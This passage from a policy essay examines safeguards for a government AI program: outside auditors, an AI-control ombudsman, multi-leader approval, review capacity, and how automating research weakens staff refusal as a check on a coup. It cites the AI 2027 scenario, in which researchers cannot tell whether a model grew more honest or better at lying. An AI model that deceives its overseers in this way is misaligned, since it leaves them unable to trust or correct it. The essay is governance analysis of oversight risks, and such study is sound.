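For board members and auditors, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested independent organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, partly because the program might already have drafted most laboratory staff. Some researchers at these organizations may be unwilling to join the program itself, so self-selection would help the board. But outside reviewers would still need clearances, and if vetting removed idealists from the program, it could also remove them from that pool. A government could reduce this problem by clearing reviewers before anyone knew which decisions they would review.

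Harris and Harris also suggest appointing an ombudsman for AI control, an idea they got from a former senior intelligence executive. The ombudsman would be a full-time technical expert who reports directly to the project's leaders and has some authority over what the project builds. This safeguard would cost little and could work well under a director who wanted to hear bad news. But if the leaders chose the ombudsman, they could choose someone who agreed with them.

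They also wanted major decisions to require approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security, strategy or control of the AI. This might help even if all the leaders started out as hawks. An official whose career depends on nothing going wrong with the AI has a selfish reason to ask for another test. The head of strategy has the opposite incentive and might overstate how close China is. Hastings-Woodhouse would guard against that by separating the people who track rivals from the people who build the system.

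One of her proposals is a separate project at a national laboratory to develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. It might suit people who couldn't or wouldn't join the main program. It would need less strict clearances and could work with foreigners. But like a separate testing institute, it would compete with the main program for idealists.

### When AI does most of the research

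All these calculations assume that people do the work. According to employees whom Harris and Harris interviewed, AI had written as much as half of the code at their laboratory by February 2025. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 by March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. The company's overall progress is only about four times as fast, because writing code is just one of the things that hold research back. (The scenario's forecasters moved their median date for such a programmer back by a year and a half in July 2025.)

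Automation would make it easier to hire only people who agree, because the project would need fewer staff. Suppose each recruit, after vetting, has a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that nobody would refuse is about two in ten million in a staff of 300, 21% in a staff of 30, and 60% in a staff of ten. Harris and Harris suggested a rule that nobody may use models that are good at persuasion alone. Extending that rule to the most powerful models would give little protection if all ten staff would obey the order.

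Refusals would also do less damage. If 100 of 300 researchers walked out of a laboratory today, much of its work would stop, but a director whose AI did nearly everything could carry on without them. Aschenbrenner thought the head of a private company with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the US government, and added in a footnote that this wouldn't require employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. One researcher told Harris and Harris that the group with access might eventually consist of one person, OpenAI's president.

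Aschenbrenner concluded that the government should be in charge, since courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. But the footnote also applies to a state program. Harris and Harris worried that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. A general's refusal matters because soldiers would have to carry out the order. If AI replaced many soldiers too, one of the checks Aschenbrenner relied on would weaken along with the researchers' influence.

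One objection to this argument is that someone who seized power would still have to deal with soldiers, judges and officials outside the program, who wouldn't obey just because it had won a research race. Another is that the remaining staff may be harder to replace. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its engineers because they are still better than Agent-3 at managing teams of AI copies and judging which research is worth doing. If ten people do a job that nobody else understands, one resignation could matter more than a hundred did before. Turner had the same idea when he put his hopes in Jeff Dean. But this leverage would last only while AI lacked those skills, and OpenBrain is already training Agent-3 to acquire them.

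Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders or report them. That might replace some of the protection that human staff provide, if the training worked and the leaders couldn't secretly undo it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Most of the small group with access think it has learned the right rules, though they have no conclusive evidence, and a larger group might have included someone who kept questioning that belief.

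Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that the program plan emergency shutdowns or military intervention in case of an attempted coup from inside. She also wanted a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the research, so that people could still check it. If development went 30 times as fast, she estimated, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review. A program that had needed 20 reviewers would then need at least 600. If it kept only 20, they could check at most about 3% of the work. If people had to review everything, the program would have to hire more staff as its AI improved, and it would be much harder to find 600 reviewers who all agreed with the director than to find 20.
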